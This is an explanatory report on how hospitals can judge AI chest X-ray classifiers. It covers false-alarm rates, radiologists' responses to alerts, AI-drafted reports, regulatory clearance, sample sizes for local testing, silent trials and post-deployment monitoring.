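The comparison of false positives favours the two physicians, because they had already judged the normal examinations to be normal, which excluded most of their own false alarms. Unlike the programs, they could also look at earlier radiographs. These advantages are unlikely to explain a 30- to 70-fold difference. The detection rates are also limited, because they were measured against a physician's suspicion of cancer rather than a confirmed diagnosis.

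Yoshida and colleagues conclude that software could feasibly replace the first reader. That depends on how well the second reader dismisses hundreds of false marks without also dismissing real lesions. A randomised trial of 10,476 people at a health screening centre (RSNA, 2023) suggests that radiologists can do this. Radiologists with AI detected nodules large enough to need follow-up in 0.59% of people, compared with 0.25% without AI, and the rate of false referrals did not differ (Medical Xpress, 2023). The radiologist made the final decision, so a false mark did not automatically become a false referral.

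Much larger projects without a control group show how many flags people have to sort through. An abstract in the European Society of Radiology's *Research Presentation Session* describes a project in which nine Czech hospitals used software from Carebot, a Prague company, for six months. Carebot and the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb supported the project.

| Stage | Radiographs |
|---|---:|
| Analysed | 96,459 |
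| Flagged by the software as abnormal | 16,030 |
| Judged suspicious for cancer by a panel of radiologists | 837 |
| Referred for immediate investigation | 211 |
| New thoracic cancers | 54 |

About one new cancer was found per 300 flags, or one per 16 radiographs that the panel judged suspicious. The software flags many kinds of abnormality, so most of the other flags were not false cancer alarms. These rates may rise, because 276 of the 837 suspicious cases were still under evaluation.

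Carebot's chief technology officer, Daniel Kvak, later presented a study of 494,688 routine radiographs from 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania. Cipriano (2026), in *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection*, reports that doctors selected 4,288 examinations for follow-up and found 209 previously undiagnosed cancers, or 4.9% of the selected examinations. This rate measures the combined performance of the software and the radiologists who reviewed its flags, so the software's own precision would be lower.

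Without a control group, nobody can tell how many of the 209 cancers the radiologists would have found without the software. The evidence for earlier detection is also weak. Among patients with a first diagnosis of lung cancer, 44.1% had stage I to III disease, compared with 29.3% of patients whose cancer was already known or treated. Those two groups would probably differ in stage even if no software were used. A fair comparison would be with newly diagnosed patients at hospitals that didn't use it.

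### How doctors respond to an alert

A correct alert can still have no effect. LungIMPACT included 558 people who were diagnosed with lung cancer, and Woznitza and colleagues grouped them by whether qXR and the radiology report had classed the radiograph as abnormal for any reason.

| qXR | Radiology report | Cancers | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
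| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

In 53 cases, the software flagged something but the report described the radiograph as normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis. Not all of these cases were errors by the radiologist, because the flag may have been for something unrelated and the cancer may not have been visible. Woznitza and colleagues say they know of only a few definite errors, but they plan a detailed review.

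Even nodule flags that the reviewers rejected carried some information. Of the 5,783 radiographs with a nodule flag they judged false, 150 (2.6%) belonged to people who later received a lung cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.7% of the radiographs in the same review that correctly had no nodule flag. Some of the 150 showed other abnormalities, so the nodule flag itself may not have been right. The difference still suggests that a patient's age and smoking history could help a radiologist decide which doubtful flags to pursue.

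Many false alerts can also change how a radiologist reads. Woznitza and colleagues warn that readers may stop trusting the software, a "cry wolf" effect, or become less alert to abnormalities on radiographs that the software calls normal. Reporters in the trial said that they quickly dismissed most false positives. This suggests that the false positives added little work, but a habit of quick dismissal could also contribute to missed true alerts.

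Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, studied whether doctors would order a CT scan after reading a chest radiograph. In an online simulation, 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments each looked at 20 radiographs, ten of them with a pneumothorax. They gave an opinion on each one, then saw the output from hChestXR and said whether they would order a CT.

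The share of responses in favour of a CT rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. It rose by 31.6 percentage points for radiographs with a pneumothorax and by 5.7 points for those without. Cırıl and colleagues describe the increase as concentrated in true cases, but this depends on half of the study's radiographs showing a pneumothorax. If 2% of 10,000 radiographs showed one, the same increases would mean about 63 more CT scans for patients with a pneumothorax and 560 more for patients without.

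The questions probably exaggerated the changes. A doctor who was initially sure that a pneumothorax was present could not request a CT until seeing the software's output. The first answer therefore counted as "no CT", and a later request for one counted as an effect of the software.

The results for subtle pneumothoraces have a similar problem. The paper reports that the share of cases caught rose from 54.8% to 85.0%, but the first figure counts only responses in which the doctor said a pneumothorax was present. Judging from the published numbers, the doctor was unsure in another 183 of the 1,155 responses and would have ordered a CT, which would have revealed the pneumothorax. Counting those responses as caught raises the starting figure to about 71% and reduces the gain from 30 points to 14, which would still be valuable. In 339 responses, the doctor had first ruled out a pneumothorax,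 and the alert led to a CT request in 211 of them.

The doctors saw only correct outputs, so the simulation can't show how they would respond to a false alert. In routine use, a false-positive rate of 2.3%, as at Basar's four hospitals, would produce about 225 false alerts per 10,000 radiographs at a prevalence of 2%. The doctors ordered a CT after 62% of the correct alerts on subtle cases they had first ruled out. If they did the same after false alerts, that would add about 140 needless scans.

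In a small experiment that Woznitza's group cites, Bernstein and colleagues showed radiologists deliberately incorrect AI results for some chest radiographs. On those images, the radiologists missed more patients who needed a CT and recommended more unnecessary scans than when they read without AI. Radiologists therefore can't be relied on to catch all of a tool's errors, and they will adopt some of them.

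One way to limit this influence is to show the software's findings only after the radiologist has finished the report. The European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes a system that looks for discrepancies between the image and the final report. The radiologist reads without interruption and forms an independent opinion. However, the system found so many discrepancies that an external radiologist had to check which ones mattered, so false alarms still took up a radiologist's time.

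### Reading time and AI-drafted reports

AI marks on an image save little reading time. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues review a study in which AI cut the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds but saved no time on radiographs that had findings. That average saving amounts to 150 seconds per 100 radiographs, which ten additional false alarms would cancel if each took 15 seconds. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* summarises a prospective study by Lemke and colleagues, in which radiologists also read faster with AI but not more accurately.

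Software that drafts the whole report saves more time, because the radiologist edits text instead of dictating it. In another study in the review by Diaz-Perdomo's group, drafts cut the average time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* reports a larger reduction, with the median falling from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For normal radiographs, the median fell to 12 seconds.

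Draft reports saved the most reading time on the radiographs where a missed finding is hardest to notice. A draft that describes a pneumothorax that isn't there gives the radiologist a specific place to check, but one that leaves out a real pneumothorax looks like any other normal report. Twelve seconds may be enough for an experienced radiologist to check a normal image, but reading times alone can't show whether radiologists check it as carefully as they would without a draft.

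The best results on the quality of AI-drafted reports come from a manufacturer, Aidoc. In November 2026, it released a preliminary study of First Read, its report-drafting software, on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Specialist radiologists rated the final reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), the radiologists found discrepancies in 3.3% of chest X-ray reports written with First Read and 4.8% of those written without it.

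That would mean 15 fewer discrepancies per 1,000 reports. The result is encouraging, and hiding each report's source from the reviewers reduces one obvious bias. But these rates cover whole reports, so better performance on common findings could improve them even if the software got worse at detecting pneumothorax. First Read is also still investigational. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had granted the software Breakthrough Device Designation, which gives a manufacturer more contact with the agency and faster review but does not authorise sales.

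### Reporting normal radiographs without a radiologist

Software that reports normal radiographs without a radiologist does so only when it detects none of the findings it covers. It is therefore safer than its sensitivity for each finding suggests, because one correct flag is enough to send the radiograph to a radiologist. If the software misses an effusion but flags an enlarged heart on the same radiograph, the radiologist can still find the effusion.

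False alarms add up across findings and reduce the number of radiographs the software can clear. AZchest had a specificity of about 87% for each of 13 chest findings. If its false alarms occurred independently, only 16% of radiographs with none of the findings would avoid a flag. The real share would be higher, because some images trigger several false alarms, but a tool with thresholds this low would leave radiologists with much of the normal work.

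Automatic reporting could save radiologists the most time in screening. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the prevalence of abnormalities on chest radiographs at 1% to 20%, so radiologists spend most of their screening time on normal images. In Kim and colleagues' Korean health-screening data, Lunit INSIGHT CXR left 4,066 of 5,887 radiographs unflagged. As a rough estimate, reporting these automatically as normal would have removed 69% of the radiographs from the queue. The number wrongly reported as normal again depends on which abnormalities are counted.

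| Important abnormality | Sensitivity | Missed cases | Missed cases among the cleared radiographs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any on CT | 70% | 187 | 1 in 22 |
| Also visible on the radiograph | 83% | 70 | 1 in 58 |
| Also clearly visible | 90% | 23 | 1 in 177 |

Of the 187 cases the software missed, 117 were not visible on the radiograph, so a radiologist would have missed most of the 187 too. The 23 that were clearly visible are harder to excuse. The software was an older version, set to a threshold meant for assisting radiologists. A lower threshold would miss fewer cases but clear fewer radiographs.

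LungIMPACT compared qXR with radiologists more recently, although only for people who turned out to have lung cancer. qXR classed 503 of the 558 radiographs as abnormal (90%), and radiologists reported 472 as abnormal (85%). If qXR had automatically reported the radiographs it classed as normal, 22 patients with an abnormal report from a radiologist would have received a normal one instead. qXR and the radiologists both classed another 33 radiographs as normal. A tool can reach 90% by flagging a large share of all radiographs, so the higher figure doesn't show that qXR is the better reader. The radiologists could also see qXR's marks, so the two results are not independent.

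*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* reviews a study in which complete, unedited AI reports had slightly more errors than radiologists' reports. Evaluators identified false-positive findings in 11.3% of their ratings of AI reports and 9.7% of their ratings of radiologists' reports, and missed findings in 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively. They accepted 70.5% of the AI reports and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports. These differences are small, but the figures are averages across all kinds of radiographs. They don't show how often the software misses findings on images it clears as normal, and that rate must be low for normal images to be reported automatically.

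Software can have high sensitivity for abnormal radiographs overall and still miss many cases of a rare finding. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 radiographs are abnormal, including 50 with a pneumothorax, and the software wrongly clears 20 of the 2,000. Its overall sensitivity is 99%, but if ten of those 20 radiographs show a pneumothorax, it has missed one pneumothorax in five. The negative predictive value would not reveal this either. A hospital would need the miss rate for each dangerous finding as well as the overall rate.

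Oxipit, the maker of ChestEye, received a European CE mark in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports normal chest radiographs without a radiologist. However, NICE, the body that advises the NHS in England on treatments and technology, lists ChestLink and qXR among 13 products that need more research for suspected lung cancer in patients referred from general practice. Its recommendation concerns software working alongside a clinician, so it does not support using the software without one.

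Legal responsibility is another obstacle. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* cites the UK's rules on medical radiation and data protection, and the lack of a clear framework for deciding who is accountable when the software makes a mistake. It also notes that developers and hospitals must first agree on what "normal" means. An old healed rib fracture or a slightly enlarged heart may need no action, but clearing such radiographs requires clinical judgement as well as detection.

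Radiologists disagree about how soon software should work alone. In a debate that RSNA reported, a speaker named Hong argued that AI can help draft and interpret reports but is "just not ready to sign them", because models still invent findings in rare and subtle cases and cannot take legal responsibility. Invented findings are mainly a problem for software that writes free text, but a classifier that only separates normal from abnormal radiographs can still label a radiograph that shows a small pneumothorax as normal.

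## What should a hospital check before deployment?

A hospital that is considering a chest X-ray classifier needs separate figures for each finding, measured at the threshold the software will use. For each finding, it should have:

- the numbers of true positives, false positives, misses and true negatives
- sensitivity and specificity, with 95% confidence intervals
- the prevalence among its own patients
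- the precision and NPV to expect at that prevalence
- the number of false positives per 100 examinations

The manufacturer can supply the sensitivity, the specificity, and the counts of true and false positives and negatives. The hospital has to find the prevalence of the finding among its own patients, and can then use Bayes' formula to calculate the positive and negative predictive values. Basar and colleagues published the same set of figures for hChestXR, so a hospital can reasonably ask other manufacturers for them.

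The figure that matters most depends on how the hospital will use the classifier. For reordering a reading list, it is the share of radiographs flagged. For alerts, both precision and the number of false positives per 100 examinations matter most. For ruling out a finding, it is sensitivity, and the lower end of the confidence interval matters more than the estimate. The hospital should write down the values it would accept before it sees any results.

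To estimate prevalence, staff can count the reports that mention the finding, as Topff and colleagues did at two Dutch hospitals. Fifty pneumothoraces in 10,000 reports would give 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.37% to 0.66%. Emergency, intensive-care and outpatient radiographs need separate counts.

### How many radiographs does a local test need?

Consecutive radiographs from the hospital itself make the fairest test, but for a rare finding the test has to be very large. To estimate sensitivity to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs approximately this many positive cases:

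Cases = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / d²

For an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138 cases. Dividing by the prevalence gives the number of consecutive radiographs expected to contain that many cases. The same formula gives the number of radiographs without the finding needed to estimate specificity, and the number of alarms needed to estimate precision. The table applies it to a tool with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

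| Aim | What experts must check | Consecutive radiographs at 2.2% prevalence | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity within 5 points | 138 positive cases | 6,300 | 27,700 |
| Sensitivity within 10 points | 35 positive cases | 1,600 | 6,900 |
| Specificity within 1 point | 750 radiographs without the finding | 770 | 760 |
| Precision within 10 points | 96 alarms (58 at 0.5%) | 2,400 | 2,400 |

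The emergency department in Alicante took about 44,350 chest radiographs in 2023, so it would need seven and a half months to collect 27,700. Experts would then have to read all of them, because a missed pneumothorax could be on any radiograph. Measuring precision takes much less work, since experts need to check only the radiographs the classifier flags.

Published tests often include far too few cases of rare findings. Basar's group tested on 21 pneumothoraces, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 71% to 97%. Each subgroup also needs the required number of cases, so a hospital that wants an equally precise estimate of sensitivity for small pneumothoraces needs 138 small ones.

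### Recalculating precision from an enriched sample

The practical alternative is to build an enriched sample, for example 138 archived radiographs with a pneumothorax and 750 consecutive radiographs without one. The hospital would measure sensitivity on the first group and specificity on the second, then recalculate precision at its own prevalence. Adding more negatives is worthwhile because it narrows the estimate of precision. With 750 negatives, a measured specificity of 98% could mean a true specificity anywhere from 97% to 99%, which at a prevalence of 0.5% gives a precision of 13% to 31%. With 3,000, the precision range is 15% to 23%.

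CXRDetectAI, a triage tool for pneumothorax and pleural effusion, shows how much the recalculation matters. When the FDA (2026) cleared the tool in July, it published a summary of a test on 839 US radiographs, 190 of them with a pneumothorax. Sensitivity was 97.4% and specificity 96.8%. The first column of counts is calculated from those percentages, and the other two show the counts for 10,000 radiographs at the same error rates.

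| | Test set | 10,000 radiographs at 2.2% | 10,000 radiographs at 0.5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True positives | 185 | 214 | 49 |
| False positives | 21 | 316 | 322 |
| Missed | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| True negatives | 628 | 9,464 | 9,628 |
| Precision | 90% | 40% | 13% |
| NPV | 99.2% | 99.94% | 99.99% |
| False positives per 100 examinations | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Across the confidence interval for specificity, 95.1% to 98.0%, precision ranges from 31% to 52% at the higher prevalence and from 9% to 20% at the lower prevalence of 0.5%. CXRDetectAI would flag only about 4–5% of radiographs, few enough to use it for reordering a reading list. If it were used to issue alerts at the lower prevalence, about seven in eight alerts would be false.

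The recalculation doesn't correct for an unusual mix of cases. In the CXRDetectAI test, 167 of the 190 pneumothoraces were at least 3 cm wide. The tool found 98% of those and 91% of the 23 smaller ones (confidence interval 72% to 99%). A hospital with mostly small pneumothoraces should expect a sensitivity nearer 91%, and it could be much lower.

Medical devices were also much more common on the positive radiographs. The published percentages imply that 134 of the 190 radiographs with a pneumothorax showed a device (71%), compared with 87 of the 649 without a pneumothorax (13%). The summary doesn't give the number of chest drains, but with an imbalance like this, software could score well partly by detecting devices. CXRDetectAI doesn't seem to have relied on devices, because by the same arithmetic it found 53 of the 56 pneumothoraces on radiographs without one. However, it wrongly flagged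 10% of the negative radiographs with a device and 2% of those without, so an intensive-care unit should expect more false alarms than the overall specificity suggests.

The Midwest also supplied about two-thirds of the radiographs with a pneumothorax but only 9% of those without one, so differences between X-ray machines can help software tell the two groups apart. A hospital that builds its own sample should take both groups from the same wards, machines and months, and should use radiographs from before any drain went in. It should also search CT reports for pneumothoraces, because chest X-ray reports include only the ones a radiologist noticed.

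### What the FDA publishes

The FDA cleared CXRDetectAI through its 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The comparison product was Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, which had a sensitivity of 88.9% and a specificity of 90.5% for pneumothorax. It was also the comparison product for qXR-PTX-PE, cleared in 2023, and SmartChest, cleared in 2024. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US rules for radiology products, gives figures for a fourth triage tool, Aidoc's BriefCase. The last two columns of the table show recalculated precision.

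| Tool | Test radiographs | With a pneumothorax | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision at 2.2% | At 0.5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CXRDetectAI | 839 | 190 (23%) | 97.4% | 96.8% | 40% | 13% |
| SmartChest | 300 | not stated | 92.7% | 97.3% | 44% | 15% |
| qXR-PTX-PE | 613 | 201 (33%) | 94.5% | 96.4% | 37% | 12% |
| BriefCase | 619 | 139 (22%) | 94.2% | 90.8% | 19% | 5% |

None of the three FDA summaries gives precision or NPV for pneumothorax. It is reasonable to omit the test-set values, because the samples were enriched. The SmartChest percentages are consistent with a test set of 150 radiographs with a pneumothorax and 150 without, in which 97% of alarms would be right. But a summary could give the expected precision at two or three realistic prevalences. If it also omits the number of positive cases, readers can't easily work out the counts.

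The recalculated figures can be too pessimistic for healthier patients. In LungIMPACT, qXR raised false pneumothorax alarms on about 0.5% of radiographs, far below the 3.6% false-positive rate for qXR-PTX-PE in the FDA test. The software versions and thresholds may differ, and the FDA test deliberately included images with hardware, scarring and other features that can cause software errors. A hospital can only learn which rate is closer to its own by testing the software on local radiographs.

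The pass marks are also low for a rare finding. For CXRDetectAI, the lower confidence limits for sensitivity and specificity had to exceed 80%, and the AUROC 0.95. At a prevalence of 0.5%, only about one in 50 alarms would be correct from a tool with exactly 80% sensitivity and specificity. The AUROC requirement makes such poor performance less likely, but it doesn't prevent a badly chosen threshold.

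All three FDA summaries limit the software to prioritising radiographs. The tools send a passive notification to the reading list, do not mark the image and are not meant to rule anything out. The SmartChest summary adds that specialists should still read unflagged cases. A hospital that used one of these products to clear radiographs as normal would be using it for a purpose the FDA had not assessed.

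The rules for manufacturers have changed since SmartChest's clearance. SmartChest's 2024 letter cites the FDA's older Quality System regulation, and CXRDetectAI's cites the new Quality Management System Regulation, which draws on the international standard ISO 13485. The cited clauses cover areas such as design, production and faulty products. They don't require manufacturers to publish precision, and the 2026 summary gives no more information on it than the earlier ones.

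### European certification and NICE

A CE mark allows a manufacturer to sell a product in Europe for a stated purpose. Decision support and triage are separate intended uses of the Annalise software under European and UK rules (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*), so a hospital should check that the certificate covers its planned use. Certification doesn't determine how the software should be set up. Hospitals that use Annalise for triage, for example, must choose which of its 124 findings will give a radiograph priority.

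Certification does not guarantee good results at a particular hospital. Duncan, Dudman and colleagues (2026), in *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms*, tested qXR, a CE-marked class IIb product, in Glasgow. Radiologists who could not see the software's output judged that 7.9% of 2,881 radiographs from general practice and outpatient clinics raised an urgent suspicion of cancer. The researchers counted a radiograph as flagged if any of five findings, such as a nodule or mass, exceeded the manufacturer's threshold. Sensitivity was below 50% in every dataset, and precision was about 30%.

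qXR has no output for urgent suspicion of cancer, so this was partly a test of which findings to combine. The researchers used two-thirds of the radiographs to build a weighted score from four of qXR's outputs and aimed to flag 15% of patients. On the remaining third, the new score found 60% of the suspicious radiographs, compared with 43% at the manufacturer's thresholds, while flagging only slightly more radiographs (12.5% against 11.1%). But on a separate sample in which most patients were inpatients, the same threshold flagged 26%. Even within one health board, a setting chosen for outpatients may not suit the wards.

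In England, the relevant guidance is NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023), which covers adults referred from primary care. NICE says there isn't enough evidence to judge the benefits, costs or risks, so the NHS should not yet use the software for clinical decisions. Centres that already have it may keep using it, but only with clinician review and a suitable evaluation framework. NICE also says access should be funded by companies, research or sources outside the core NHS budget.

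In March 2026, Woznitza and colleagues wrote that NICE had still not recommended any AI product for reading chest X-rays. The UK government has set up a £21 million fund for diagnostic AI, and chest X-rays are one of its priorities. The fund is compatible with NICE's position if hospitals use the money to collect the missing evidence.

NICE's research list includes outcomes that accuracy studies often leave out, such as the number of CT referrals, technical failures, and performance on people whose images are hard to read because of scoliosis or severe obesity. Technical failures can outnumber cases of a rare finding. In Glasgow, the system could not fetch 59 of roughly 3,000 radiographs from the server. At a prevalence of 0.5%, 3,000 radiographs would contain about 15 pneumothoraces.

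### What STARD-AI asks for

STARD-AI is a checklist for researchers who report how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition. EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025) records its publication in *Nature Medicine* in September 2025. According to *AUDIT-AI*, a study's own copy of the checklist, it has 40 items, of which 14 are new for AI and four are revised versions of older ones. These matter most for rare findings:

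| Item | What researchers should report | Why it matters for a rare finding |
|---|---|---|
| 15c | The threshold, the reason for it, and whether they chose it in advance | A threshold chosen on the test data can make results look too good |
| 22 | The intended sample size and how they determined it | A large study may contain very few positive cases |
| 26a | How severe the condition was in those who had it | Large pneumothoraces are easier to find |
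| 26b | Which other conditions the remaining patients had | Lung disease and earlier surgery cause false alarms |
| 28 | Whether the data match how the condition occurs among intended patients | Enriched samples don't |
| 30 | A table of the software's results against the reference standard | It contains the four counts |
| 31 | Accuracy estimates and their precision | Few cases give wide confidence intervals |

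In item 31, "precision" means the narrowness of the confidence interval, not the share of alarms that are correct. No item covers that share at a realistic prevalence.

STARD-AI sets no minimum standard for performance, and a filled-in checklist doesn't guarantee that a study reported every item. For example, the sample size entry is blank in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, which researchers filled in for a study of acoustic data. A hospital should check what the study reported for each item above instead of accepting a statement that it followed the guideline.

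### Running the software silently

In a silent trial, the software analyses new patients' radiographs in the hospital where it will work, but staff don't see its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines these trials as prospective testing that doesn't affect care. They can reveal problems that tests on archived images would miss. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in a silent trial, which is no better than chance. The developers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

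Bramley and colleagues ran the Annalise software silently at seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester to decide which findings should give a radiograph priority for possible lung cancer. It analysed 13,802 consecutive radiographs from general practice in June and July 2024. That group would have contained too few cancers to measure sensitivity well, so the researchers also ran the software on 1,282 earlier radiographs from patients with confirmed lung cancer. They compared three settings:

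| Findings that give priority | Known cancers flagged | General practice radiographs flagged | Estimated precision | Estimated NPV |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% | 8.4% | 99.90% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% | 4.4% | 99.95% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% | 2.6% | 99.96% |

The trusts' clinicians chose 32 findings. Compared with the 18-finding setting, their setting would flag about seven more cancers among the 13,802 patients and add about 1,490 false flags, or more than 200 for each extra cancer. The NPVs of the two settings are too similar to have helped the clinicians choose between them.

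Experts didn't check the 13,802 radiographs, so precision and NPV depend on the assumption that 1% showed a detectable cancer. Bramley and colleagues tested assumptions from 0.5% to 2% and found that specificity hardly changed. Precision, however, would range from about 2% to 9% at the chosen setting. The sensitivities are probably too high for lung cancer in general, because the researchers left out cancers for which the original report described no abnormality. They also chose the findings using the same radiographs on which they measured performance.

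In a silent trial lasting a few weeks, a hospital can measure the share of radiographs the software flags, without any expert readings. This share shows how much priority work the software would create. The trial can't show how doctors will respond to the flags, because they don't see them.

Hospitals have little formal guidance on how to run a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI after development, cites earlier work that found no formal standard for silent trials in healthcare. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, an international project called CANAIRI is writing a standard, and the project's leader would like silent trials to become mandatory.

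### Monitoring after launch

Once the software is in use, staff can count its flags for each finding by week, ward and X-ray machine, as well as failed analyses and disagreements with the final report. They can do this without knowing which radiographs truly show a finding. A sudden change in these counts is a reason to investigate, especially after the software is updated or new equipment arrives.

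Tracking the flag rate is a good way to detect extra false alarms but a poor way to detect missed cases. Suppose a department takes 850 chest radiographs a week, 0.5% of them with a pneumothorax, and uses a tool with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The department would see about 21 flags in a typical week, usually varying by chance between 12 and 30. If a new machine doubled the false-positive rate, the count would rise to about 38 and the problem would soon be obvious. If sensitivity fell by half, the count would drop only from 21 to 19.

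A hospital can measure precision by having a radiologist check every flagged case, but measuring sensitivity also requires checking unflagged radiographs, because they include all the missed cases. When a finding is common, a random sample of them can be enough. In the invented effusion test, the tool left 750 radiographs unflagged and missed 30 effusions. A random sample of 300 unflagged radiographs would contain about 12 of the missed effusions, enough to estimate sensitivity at between about 77% and 92%.

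The method works much less well for pneumothorax. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the tool would leave about 9,756 of 10,000 radiographs unflagged, including five that show a pneumothorax. A random sample of 500 unflagged radiographs would probably contain none of the five. Finding no misses in that sample would still be consistent with a sensitivity as low as 44%.

Staff can find more of the missed cases by checking unflagged radiographs if the report mentions a pneumothorax, if a CT soon afterwards showed one, or if the patient received a chest drain. When the software provides scores, they can also check radiographs that scored just below the threshold. They still need to check a random sample of the remaining radiographs, because the software and the radiologist will have missed some of the same cases. If staff check only one in ten of a group, each miss they find there should count as ten.

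Checking only the cases where the software and the radiology report disagree is not enough, because this can leave out findings that both caught or both missed. The 79% sensitivity for pneumothorax in LungIMPACT's expert review has this limitation.

Evidence from routine monitoring is scarce. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that many of them recommend monitoring, but that practical standards do not fully specify what to measure, how often to review it or when to act. The Manchester trusts follow their silent trial with monitoring, but Bramley and colleagues give no results from it.

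A hospital therefore has to set its own limits and name someone with the authority to switch the software off. It can also keep the enriched sample from its first test and run each new version of the software on it. Since the radiographs stay the same, any change in the results must come from the software or its settings. Changes in patients or X-ray machines will show up only in new radiographs, so the sample needs fresh cases from time to time.
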